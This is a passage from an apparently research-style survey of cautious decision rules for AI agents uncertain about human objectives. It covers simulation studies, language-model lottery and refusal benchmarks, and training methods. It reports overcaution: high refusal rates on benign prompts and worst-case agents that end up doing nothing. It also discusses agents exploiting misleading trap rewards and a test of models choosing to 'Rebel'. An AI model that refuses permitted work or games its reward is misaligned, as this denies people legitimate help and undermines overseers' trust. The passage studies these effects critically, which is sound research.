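A worst-case robot must also decide how often its imaginary adversary may switch candidates. It can evaluate a whole path under one candidate at a time:

choose the path that maximizes the minimum over w of (total reward of the path under w)

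Or it can take the worst candidate separately at each step:

choose the path that maximizes the sum over steps of (minimum over w of the reward at that step)

The per-step rule is more cautious, sometimes unreasonably so. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar patches. One candidate objective values them at 3 and −3, and the other at −3 and 3. The path is worth 0 under both candidates, but the per-step rule scores it at −6 because it uses the lower value for each patch. An agent following the rule therefore rejects the path based on an objective that matches neither candidate.

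Yet the per-step rule was much more reliable in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the robot had only a limited sample of candidates. The per-step rule works if each kind of terrain gets a very low value from at least one candidate in the sample, while the whole-path rule needs a single candidate that gives every kind a very low value.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are four unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled candidate has an independent 10% chance of rating each one as terrible. With 50 candidates, there is a 98% chance that every terrain has at least one candidate that rates it as terrible, but only a 0.5% chance that at least one candidate rates all four as terrible.

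If this explanation is right, the result is due to small samples and doesn't show that the per-step attitude is better. The per-step rule does have a practical advantage, because the lowest values of the cells form an ordinary reward function that any standard planner can use.

### Comparisons with the same posterior

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) ran the control that Lavaland lacked. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward for labelling images of handwritten digits. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help, always earns 0.25. They then showed the agent letters and pictures of clothing, without telling it that these were unfamiliar or that one action was safe.

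The k-of-N agent repeatedly draws N networks and improves its policy under the average of the k that give it the lowest reward. The 10-of-10 version is risk-neutral, and 1-of-20 is close to CVaR with α = 5%. When the 1-of-20 agent planned for one image at a time, it asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. Agents that relied on a single network asked for help with about 2% of the clothing and 1% of the letters. The letters that the 1-of-20 agent labelled as digits tended to be ones that look like digits, such as o, s and z.

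The agent asked for help more often as k/N fell, even though the set of networks stayed the same, so the caution itself made a difference. It made less difference when the agent planned for a whole collection of images at once. The 1-of-20 agent then asked for help with only 29% of the clothing, because planning this way has the same weakness as the whole-path rule. The networks that are worst for the collection as a whole aren't the worst for each image.

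However, a risk-neutral agent with an accurate posterior would also have asked for help. If a shoe is equally likely to count as any of the ten digits, each label is worth 0.1 on average, which is less than the 0.25 for asking for help. The networks extrapolated too confidently, and caution partly made up for their overconfidence.

A second task isolates risk aversion better. There is no help action, and label a earns a + 1 if it is right and −(a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. An agent that thinks all ten digits are equally likely expects −0.1 from every label, so it has no reason to prefer one based on expected value. But the standard deviation of the reward rises from 0.37 for label 0 to 3.4 for label 9. As predicted, the more cautious agents chose lower labels for clothing. The effect on letters was smaller when they planned for the whole collection.

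A third task adds a help action worth 0.05 when it is available and −1.22 when it isn't. On unfamiliar images, the cautious agents asked for help when they could, and otherwise chose low labels. This caution also affected their work on ordinary digits. These figures are for agents that planned for one image at a time:

| Task | Rule | Correct labels | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, help worth 0.25 | 10-of-10 | 99.4% | 0.02% |
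| | 1-of-20 | 96.9% | 2.8% |
| Third task, help available | 10-of-10 | 99.3% | 0.07% |
| | 1-of-20 | 84.1% | 10.4% |
| Third task, help unavailable | 10-of-10 | 99.3% | 0% |
| | 1-of-20 | 88.5% | 0% |

In the first task the cautious agent lost about 2% of the available reward. In the third it mislabelled 5% of familiar digits when help was available and 11% when it wasn't, while the risk-neutral agent got nearly all of them right. We can't compare these losses with a gain in accuracy on unfamiliar images, because a picture of a shoe has no correct digit. Mohammedalamen and colleagues judged the agent's behaviour on those images by whether it looked cautious.

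Another experiment used a simple driving world. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and driving fast on the road was always rewarding. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the risk-neutral agents almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalized from collisions beside the road to collisions on it, and the cautious agents gave those networks more weight.

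In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) measured how caution affected the true reward. A robot in a 12-by-12 grid shows a simulated person several possible reward functions. For each of a batch of maps, the person picks the function that produces the best behaviour, and the robot updates its posterior much as in inverse reward design. One planner then maximizes expected reward under that posterior. Others subtract a multiple of the variance or take the worst case at each cell.

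In one experiment, new features kept appearing. While the robot was most uncertain, the cautious planner's paths had almost half the variance of the risk-neutral planner's. But the cautious planner is designed to reduce variance, so this isn't evidence that it prevented harm. Measured by the true reward function, caution led to much lower rewards until the posterior settled, which was about when the risk-neutral planner became optimal. Stronger penalties made the robot stay close to its starting point.

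We should expect this when the posterior is sound. The simulated person knew the true reward function and answered rationally, so the posterior mean was a good guide. Asking more informative questions helped more than caution did. With ten maps in a batch, the robot identified the true function after one query, which took ten answers. An earlier method that used one map needed about 50 queries to get close and never fully identified it.

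### When the prior is badly wrong

Caution should be most useful when the agent's probabilities are wrong. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent chooses between two arms, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000, which is about 1% judging by the regret figures.

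The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm pays more in the ordinary Bayesian way but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents use the same hypotheses and assign a probability to the risky world. Regret here compares each agent with a policy that knows the true world:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
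| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The comparison isolates the effect of caution well, and the result depends entirely on the prior. A Bayesian agent with the right prior avoided the trap as well as the infra-Bayesian agent did. With the wrong prior, the Bayesian agent seems to have kept pulling the better arm until the first catastrophe, since a 1% risk per pull gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls.

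The prior had to be very wrong for this to happen. Once a risk-neutral agent knows which arm pays more, it avoids that arm if it assigns the risky world a probability above 4%. So even an agent that put this probability at 5% when it was really 99% would have avoided the arm.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had a regret of 39.6, the same as if it had pulled the worse arm 99 times. It earned about 0.3 a pull when 0.7 was available. The Bayesian agent lost only about 15 per run on average, even counting each of its rare catastrophes as a loss of 1,000.

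Another of their experiments is less informative. The chance of a reward changes every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme case, but they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would pick the second arm too.

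Both experiments concern uncertainty about the world. The agent sees each loss as it happens and can learn from it. An agent with the wrong objective might cause the same damage but record it as a success.

### Avoiding the trap without reaching the goal

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, studies an agent whose observed reward is misleading. The goal pays 10, each step loses 0.1, and a trap pays 4 on every visit although the true objective penalizes it. With Singha's settings, the agent scores an action by

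μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

where μ is the average of five estimates of the action's value, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of ratings from three simulated people. Singha removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Agent on the 6-by-6 grid | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| One estimate, no discount | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of uncertainty, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for disagreement between ratings only | 9 |
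| Discount for disagreement between estimates only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

The second row is the control, an agent that measured its uncertainty but did not act on it. It visited the trap almost as often as an agent that ignored uncertainty, so most of the reduction in visits came from the discount.

But the discount may also have stopped the agent from doing its task. Its true return was −4.0, exactly what an agent gets by wandering for the full 40 steps without reaching the goal. That is hard to reconcile with its observed return of 9.1, which suggests that it did reach the goal. On a 10-by-10 grid, the method reduced trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard learner. Its average reward there was 1.23, while an agent that walked straight to the goal would earn about 8. Singha says the low reward is intentional because the agent avoids the traps, but that doesn't explain why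 the reward for reaching the goal is missing.

The formula also has a flaw when values are negative. Greater uncertainty increases the divisor, which brings a negative score closer to zero and makes a bad action look better. For example, an action worth −3 with a total uncertainty of 1 scores −1.5 and beats an action that is certainly worth −2. Singha proves that the score falls as uncertainty rises, but only for positive values.

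Singha also tested a simulated walking robot. Standard methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounted agent reached about 110. Singha counts this as a success because a reference policy trained to avoid jerky movements averaged 108. But a method that had learned less could have reached the same score.

### What the designers built in

In all these worlds, the designer chose the hazard and usually put it where the agent was uncertain. Singha's third simulated rater gives ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so disagreement between the raters practically marks the traps on the map. In Lavaland, the dangerous terrain is also the only unfamiliar one. (Caution would keep the robot away from a valuable novelty just as firmly.)

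Caution would protect much less against a hazard that looked familiar. Suppose the training lawn had contained seedlings, and Alice hadn't noticed that the robot trampled them. Under the likelihood formula, the robot would treat its path over the seedlings as evidence that Alice approved. With more such evidence, the candidate objectives would converge, so planning for the worst of them would offer little protection.

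The designers also gave each agent a safe option. The digit agent could ask for help, the driver could brake, and the agent choosing between two arms could always pull the one without a trap. But the agents had to learn that the option was safe. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digit images, more cautious rules no longer led to more requests for help, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help brought a reliable reward.

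Finally, the true reward is usually among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work when it isn't. If the robot recorded terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would describe what Alice wants, so the robot would be planning for the worst of several wrong objectives. The people in these experiments were simulated too. In Liampas's grid, the person who answered the robot's questions already knew the true reward function, which a real user wouldn't be able to write down.

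## What caution costs, in theory and in current language models

The cautious agents in simulated worlds had a safe fallback and only a few dangers to consider. An agent that works for people can be wrong about their wishes in many more ways. Critics of caution argue that a cautious agent in this position will find something wrong with every available action and so will do nothing.

### From many candidates to no action

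The argument is simplest for the worst-case rule. A worst-case agent takes an action only if the action's lowest score across all candidate objectives is above the default's, which is always zero. Adding a candidate objective can reduce an action's lowest score but can't increase it.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions, and each candidate has an independent 5% chance of rating any given action below zero:

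| Candidates on the list | Actions that no candidate rates below zero, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 599 |
| 50 | 77 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 200 | 0.04 |

Assuming independence exaggerates the problem. Candidate objectives learned from the same evidence will mostly agree about which actions are harmful, and if they agreed completely, 950 actions would remain. But a designer who worries about misspecification will want candidates that disagree with the rest, and these rule out the most additional actions.

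In the running example, candidate C is enough to make a worst-case agent wait, even though its probability is 1%. Waiting avoids an expected loss of only 0.01 under C but gives up expected gains of 3.58 under A and B, so on average it is worse than Modest by 3.57.

Rules that use probabilities are more resistant because they depend on the total probability of the bad candidates, not on how many there are. Splitting C into a hundred variants wouldn't change the choice. With the lower confidence bound, the agent prefers Modest to Wait until k reaches about 3.9, and with CVaR until α falls below 1.5%. The objection applies mainly to extreme caution. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism, where an agent maximizes its worst possible return, did more harm than good.

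Caution also makes an agent miss good surprises. Suppose an unfamiliar action is either always worth 1 or always worth −1, with equal probability, and the agent will have 100 chances to take it. After the first attempt, a person tells the agent which it is. A risk-neutral agent tries the action once and continues only if it is worth 1, which earns 49.5 on average. A worst-case agent never tries, because its first attempt might lose 1.

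Cohen and Hutter's agent is designed to avoid novelty, which is sensible when a bad first attempt would be very harmful. In this example, a risk-neutral agent would also refuse to try if it could lose more than 100 on the first failure. The complaint about avoiding novelty applies to new things that the agent could try with little loss and then abandon.

### Four replies

Defenders of caution can tell the agent to discard implausible candidates, to measure regret instead of reward, or to ask a person. They can also accept the loss. The table applies these replies to the running example, assuming that a question costs 0.5 and reveals the true objective:

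| Reply | What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discard C, then use the worst case | Chooses Modest | 3.57 |
| Minimize the largest regret | Chooses Modest | 3.57 |
| Allow questions, keep the worst-case rule | Waits without asking | 0 |
| Allow questions, minimize the largest regret | Asks, then takes the best option | 7.88 |
| Accept the loss | Waits | 0 |

Discarding C lets the agent act again, but it ignores how bad C might be. If Modest scored −1,000 under C, its average would be −6.4, and an agent that had discarded C would still choose Modest. The result can also depend on how the designer divides up the candidates. Suppose the agent ignores every candidate with a probability below 5%. If someone rewrites B as 19 variants at 1% each, the agent discards them all and picks Bold.

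Cohen and Hutter's rule, which adds candidates from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, avoids that mistake but has a similar weakness. With β = 0.95, the agent originally keeps A and B and chooses Modest. After the split, it keeps A and 16 of the 20 candidates that each have a probability of 1%. If it breaks ties at random, it has an 80% chance of including C, which would make it wait.

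Measuring regret changes how the agent evaluates inaction, because regret counts missed gains. In the running example, Wait has a largest regret of 10. In the example with the unfamiliar action, never trying has a largest regret of 100, compared with 1 for trying once. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with the worst-case rule, although the two agree only in special cases.

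*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives a practical reason for preferring the regret rule to the worst-case rule. Someone planning how much electricity generation to build might include a scenario that also requires expensive hydrogen infrastructure. The worst-case rule gives that scenario great influence, even though the choice of generating capacity doesn't affect the hydrogen bill. Such fixed costs cancel out when calculating regret. The regret rule also did better on average in a simulation, but this is weak evidence because the simulation covered only one random problem.

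However, a very unlikely candidate can still stop an agent that minimizes regret from acting. If Bold and Modest both scored −20 under C, each would have a largest regret of 20, compared with 10 for Wait, and the agent would wait however improbable C was. The choice can also depend on options that the agent would never take. Suppose we keep the original scores and add an option that scores 13 under A and −1,000 under B and C. The largest regret is then 9 for Modest and 8 for Bold, so the agent switches from Modest to Bold.

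Caution can also be hard to compute. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) considers a system that doesn't know its user's utility function, and notes that computing minimax regret directly is often infeasible because there are too many possible decisions and utility functions.

Asking a person seems the most natural reply, but it doesn't help a strict worst-case agent. If C is true, the agent pays for the answer and then learns that it should do nothing, so asking has a worst case of −0.5. The most that an agent would pay for the answer depends on its rule:

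| Rule | Most it would pay to ask |
|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 0.05 |
| Expected value | 1.58 |
| Lower confidence bound, k = 1 | 2.5 |
| Minimax regret | 6 |

Asking therefore works well for some cautious agents, but not for the one that most needs help to act.

Accepting the loss is reasonable if the disaster is bad enough. Waiting has a higher average payoff than Modest when Modest's payoff under C is below −358, but an expected-value maximizer that knew this payoff would also wait.

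The objection and most of the replies also assume that the agent has a harmless default, but an agent running a power grid may not have one. If a patient needed treatment under objective C and waiting scored −2, the same worst-case agent would choose Modest, whose lowest score is −1.

### Sure things and gambles

A language model usually has a default as well, which may be to refuse a request or recommend the safer option. Researchers have measured how often models do these things, but their tests don't measure objective-risk aversion because they don't vary how uncertain the model is about what people want. Lottery tests give the model the payoffs and their probabilities, and refusal tests measure how many harmless requests it declines. A more direct test would keep the payoffs fixed, make the instructions more or less ambiguous, and record whether the model asks, compromises or acts on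 its best guess.

Lottery tests can still show whether a model is generally cautious. The largest recent one is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a coin flip. In the basic version, the coin flip pays 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times and fitted a curve to find the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which a model would choose either option half the time.

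The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a risk-neutral model's certainty equivalent would measure about 9.5, because a model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10 is counted as switching halfway between the two. The certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose towards this value over successive generations, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular in the smaller models. GPT-5.4 nano was still at 7.06, but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a token of neutral.

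Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly answer these questions by calculating expected value. The older models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt showed all the sure amounts together or asked for reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. But most older models could already do the arithmetic. When they chose the option with lower expected value, they had usually calculated correctly and then based their choice on details of the story instead. Among choices that followed expected value, the share in which the model ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

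The main comparison covered nine models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Some of them became more cautious when the tokens were for someone else:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
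| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Opus 5 would give up about 1.5 tokens, compared with the neutral reading, to spare a person the gamble. The models' choices may reflect an assumption that people dislike risk, and needn't reflect the models' own attitude to it.

GPT-5.6 looks completely neutral in this table, but it is more cautious with large sums of money. In another experiment, the gamble paid either 50% or 150% of its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 gave up about 8% of the average to avoid the gamble. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 15%, and Sonnet 5 gave up 24%, so it would accept a guaranteed $7.6 million instead of a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million. A designer who tests a model only with small sums could misjudge how it will behave with large ones.

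Across 13 realistic scenarios, Opus 5 differed most from the other models. It gave up more than 20% of the average outcome in six of them, while most models stayed close to risk-neutral in nearly all. In one scenario, an AI could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a coin flip between 80 and 10. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14 and explained that it didn't value independent decision-making for its own sake. If that explanation is accurate, we can't infer its attitude to risk from this choice, because an agent that doesn't want more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it.

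Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 is substantially more stable than the other models in that test, but their table shows that it is the least stable. The standard deviation of its certainty equivalent was 0.31 tokens, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 were all below 0.04. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately changed Opus 5's result by about 1.5 tokens and didn't affect the other three.

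The benchmark also provides little evidence about rare disasters. All of its gambles are coin flips, whereas the inaction objection depends on possibilities such as C, which has a probability of 1%. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent.

### Refusals

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 but left it out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused every question about tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no consequences. It also refused 69% of questions about tokens for a person. In the realistic scenarios, it refused 70% of questions about AI and 33% of questions about human affairs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 received the same prompts and refused none.

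The refusals came from a safety filter that was probably reacting to the prompt's wording, though the paper describes them as extreme risk aversion. The filter gave no reason for refusing. In the scenario about AI autonomy, the refusal rate was 89% when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. An attitude to risk shouldn't depend so heavily on the order of the options.

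Filters also cause many of the refusals of ordinary requests. In August 2026, Jordan tested six deployed models on prompts that look dangerous but aren't (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer one. On OR-Bench-Hard, another such set, a filter blocked 17.4% of Opus 5's replies, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%.

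Refusal rates can be much higher in sensitive fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of prompts about biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6% of all prompts in the test, not just the benign ones. The benign figures come from just 12 prompts, each run five times, so they may not represent biology questions in general. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under one alternative framing of the same requests.

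These figures show that refusing by default can harm people with legitimate questions, but not that uncertainty about people's wishes caused the refusals. A developer may have set a strict rule for biology, and a model that follows it could have little uncertainty about what the developer wants.

### Training for caution

Researchers can also train a model to be cautious and test how far that caution generalizes. So far they have done this with risk aversion over resources, which Thornley and MacAskill hope would make a misaligned AI cooperate in exchange for payment.

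Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether the trait carries over from small gambles to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each, a "Cooperate" option offered a high chance of a modest prize, and a "Rebel" option offered a lower chance of a vast one. They compared four methods:

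| Method | What it does | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some questions where the best options are exactly equal | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Trains the model to prefer a risk-averse answer to a risk-neutral one | 52% |
| Activation steering | Changes the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

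The improvement is large, but even the best methods left the model choosing the risky option about a third of the time. If a model failed independently 30% of the time, it would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once in ten such choices. The results also varied between versions of the experiment. An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reported 46% for DPO and poor performance from steering on Qwen.

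A separately trained reward model, which only had to score answers, ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs. Recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one, so this doesn't show that a model trained with such scores would choose reliably.

The target utility function, −exp(−0.01x), can also make the right answer extreme. Dhoot and colleagues reproduce a medium-stakes question in which the model already has $70,000. One option has an 86% chance of winning $28,000, and the other has a 78% chance of winning $890,000. If the model doesn't win, it loses the whole $70,000. The first option is worth about $14,000 on average and the second about $679,000, yet the first is the right answer for the target agent. With this utility function, the loss matters so much that the agent prefers a 14% chance of losing everything to a 22% chance, despite the much larger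 prize. A model could therefore answer such questions correctly by always choosing the smaller chance of loss, without having learned the intended trade-off.

Dhoot and colleagues repeated three of the methods on four newer models and compared them with character training. For this they wrote a short description of a risk-averse agent, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained each model to behave as if the description were in its prompt. The training used 960 open-ended situations and none of the benchmark's lists of options. These are the rates of choosing the target agent's option at the highest stakes:

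| Model | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | DPO | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0% | 63.3% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 38.5% | 31.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 33.5% | 86.5% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

The last column favours character training because it shows the best of twelve descriptions on the benchmark, while each of the other methods had one run. None of these methods worked well on all four models. DPO hardly changed three of them, although *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* had found it consistently stronger than supervised fine-tuning. That study also found that instructions in the prompt largely lost their effect on new cases. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, by contrast, putting the character-training descriptions in the prompt produced rates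 of about 85% to 88% on all four models, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes, though this protection is lost if someone removes the prompt.

The format of the question also mattered. When questions were reworded, for instance to make the choice part of a larger task or to have the model act through a software tool, the two character-trained Qwen models chose the target agent's option 90% and 95% of the time. The other training methods averaged 46% to 57% on those models. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options and asked how to divide a budget, models trained with the other methods often put all of it into the gamble.

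Training a model to be cautious with one good didn't always make it cautious with others either. After character training, Gemma-4-31B chose the target agent's option in 81% of questions about computing time, up from 23%. For lives saved the rate stayed at 15%, and for a user's money it rose only from 21% to 26%. This limited transfer might suit Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, which requires the AI to be cautious only with its own resources.

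Gemma-4-31B also became too cautious after character training. On a set of favourable bets designed to detect excessive risk aversion, its acceptance rate fell from 82% to 61.5%, while supervised fine-tuning and tie training raised the rate to over 96%. Another test used gambles that the target agent would accept but an agent ten times as risk-averse would refuse. The target agent would value a coin flip for $100 at about $38, and the more cautious agent would value it at about $7. The character-trained model made the overcautious choice every time. Although it had the best score in the table above, it had learned to prefer safe options but not to recognise when a risk was worth taking.

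## How to set the degree of caution

A cautious rule settles an agent's choice only after somebody has fixed its risk parameter. In the running example, each of these rules can lead to any of the three options:

| Rule | Bold | Modest | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | k below 0.59 | k from 0.59 to 3.9 | k above 3.9 |
| CVaR | α above 46% | α from 1.5% to 46% | α below 1.5% |
| Multiplier criterion | λ above 8.2 | λ from 0.22 to 8.2 | λ below 0.22 |
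| Posterior mean mixed with worst case | ε below 0.39 | ε from 0.39 to 0.78 | ε above 0.78 |

So how cautious a rule is depends on the value of its parameter. An agent with k = 0.5 makes the same choice as an expected-value maximizer, and an agent that uses CVaR with α = 1% makes the same choice as a worst-case agent.

The boundaries also depend on the payoffs. If Modest scored −20 under C instead of −1, the agent would start waiting at k = 1.4 rather than 3.9. The boundary between Modest and Wait also depends on the choice of reference point, which here sets the value of waiting to zero. A value of k that worked well in one setting may therefore produce quite different behaviour in another.

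### Choosing a confidence level

One method is to decide how often the agent may be disappointed. The designer picks a small probability δ and sets k so that

P(reward below mean − k · standard deviation) ≤ δ

If rewards follow a bell curve, δ = 5% gives k = 1.64. If the designer assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, a standard inequality limits the probability to 1/(1 + k²), which gives k = 4.4. In the running example, the first value leads to Modest and the second to Wait, although both correspond to 95% confidence.

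The bell-curve guarantee also fails here. At k = 1.64, Modest should have only a 5% chance of falling below its bound of 2.08, but it has a 20% chance of yielding 2 or less. If the bound has to hold for 1,000 options at once, the designer must divide δ by 1,000, which raises k to 3.9 even for a bell curve.

This method suits caution about estimation error. When the uncertainty comes from a limited number of noisy ratings, collecting a hundred times as many reduces the standard deviation of the estimate to a tenth, and the penalty shrinks with it without any change to k.

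However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of its error estimate. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method bases its penalty on the reward model's average error, which they note may make their bounds too conservative. Underestimating the error is more dangerous. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies tests that choose between two hypotheses when someone may have corrupted a small share of the data. A test built for too small a share can fail completely, even when the shortfall is a vanishing fraction of the true share. So a designer can't assume that a slightly overconfident posterior will make the guarantee only slightly wrong.

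### How hard the feared model would be to detect

A designer who fears that the model is wrong can ask how wrong it could be without anyone noticing. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use this question to limit how much caution is plausible. For each λ, the multiplier criterion has a feared distribution, which shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones. The designer imagines a statistical test that sees T observations and must decide whether they came from the reference model or the feared one. The detection-error probability is

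d = ½ · P(test picks the feared model, if the reference is true) + ½ · P(test picks the reference, if the feared model is true)

The fear is reasonable when d is close to 50%, because the data can hardly distinguish the models. If d is close to zero, the data would already have ruled out the feared model. The designer picks an acceptable d, often 20%, and calculates the λ that produces it.

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* works through a simple case where random shocks follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and the feared model shifts their mean by w. Then

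d = Φ(−|w| · √T / 2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The lecture applies this to 235 quarters of American consumption data, under one model in which shocks to consumption are permanent and another in which they slowly fade. Caution here is a number γ that economists usually read as risk aversion:

| Detection error | γ if shocks are permanent | γ if shocks fade |
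|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 15 | 69 |
| 20% | 23 | 110 |
| 10% | 34 | 168 |
| 5% | 44 | 215 |

The first model needs a γ of about 50 to account for the returns on shares and safe assets, and the second needs about 75. The formula gives detection errors of 3% and 28%, respectively. The larger γ therefore corresponds to a feared alternative that is harder to rule out, which is why QuantEcon recommends holding d fixed, rather than the risk parameter, when comparing models.

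In the running example, suppose the agent serves many users and believes that 80% of them want A. It switches from Bold to Modest at λ = 8.2, where its feared model for Bold has only 36% wanting A. A test between these two models would pick the wrong one about 28% of the time if the agent has learned what one user wants, and about 7% of the time if it has learned what ten want. If the designer requires an error rate of at least 20%, the agent can be cautious enough to choose Modest after one user but not after ten.

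That is sensible for a population of users, but a single person has only one objective, so observing that person for longer never provides a second sample. The designer can test the agent's model of how the person behaves, but that is different from sampling objectives.

The threshold is also largely a convention. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) takes its 20% threshold from earlier work and calls the weight of one-half arbitrary. The method does not require a stricter threshold for a surgical robot than for a vacuum cleaner.

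A further complication is that the feared model depends on the option. At λ = 8.2, A's feared probability is 0.36 for Bold but 0.75 for Modest, so the same λ gives a detection error of 28% for Bold and 48% for Modest. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) avoids this by setting one size of feared error for the whole model and using it to compare different estimators.

### Tuning against people's judgments

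A designer can also try several values of k and let people judge the results. The agent makes choices in n cases that its training left out, people score the choices, and the designer keeps

the k that maximizes (1/n) · Σ (score of the agent's choice in case i with parameter k)

This tuning can correct for a bad posterior even if no one knows why it is bad. Suppose the agent always gives A a probability of 0.80. If A is the true objective in 80% of the test cases, Bold scores best and tuning leaves the agent risk-neutral. If A is true in fewer than 57% of them, with B and C in their usual proportions, Modest scores better and tuning raises k above 0.59.

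Finding this out takes many judgments. If A is true in half the cases, Modest leads by only 0.9 per case on average, and the lead reaches twice its standard error after about 225 cases. Rare objectives are even harder to detect, since an objective that is true in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 cases.

People's scores may also be a poor guide to how much risk they would accept. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews the evidence on measuring attitudes to risk. In experiments by Holt and Laury, people were more cautious with real payoffs than with imagined ones, and raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. An agent tuned on imagined stakes would probably be too bold with real ones. Different methods of measurement even give different results about which people are the most cautious.

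### Letting the evidence set the level

The methods so far fix a parameter in advance. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that becomes more cautious when its models explain its experience badly. After t observations, its concern is

concern = (1/(c · t)) · log(best fit among all alternatives / best fit among the agent's models)

A model's fit is the probability it gave to what the agent saw. The set of alternatives is much wider than the agent's own set of models. The term c is a constant. The concern replaces 1/λ in the multiplier criterion, and the agent averages that criterion over its models.

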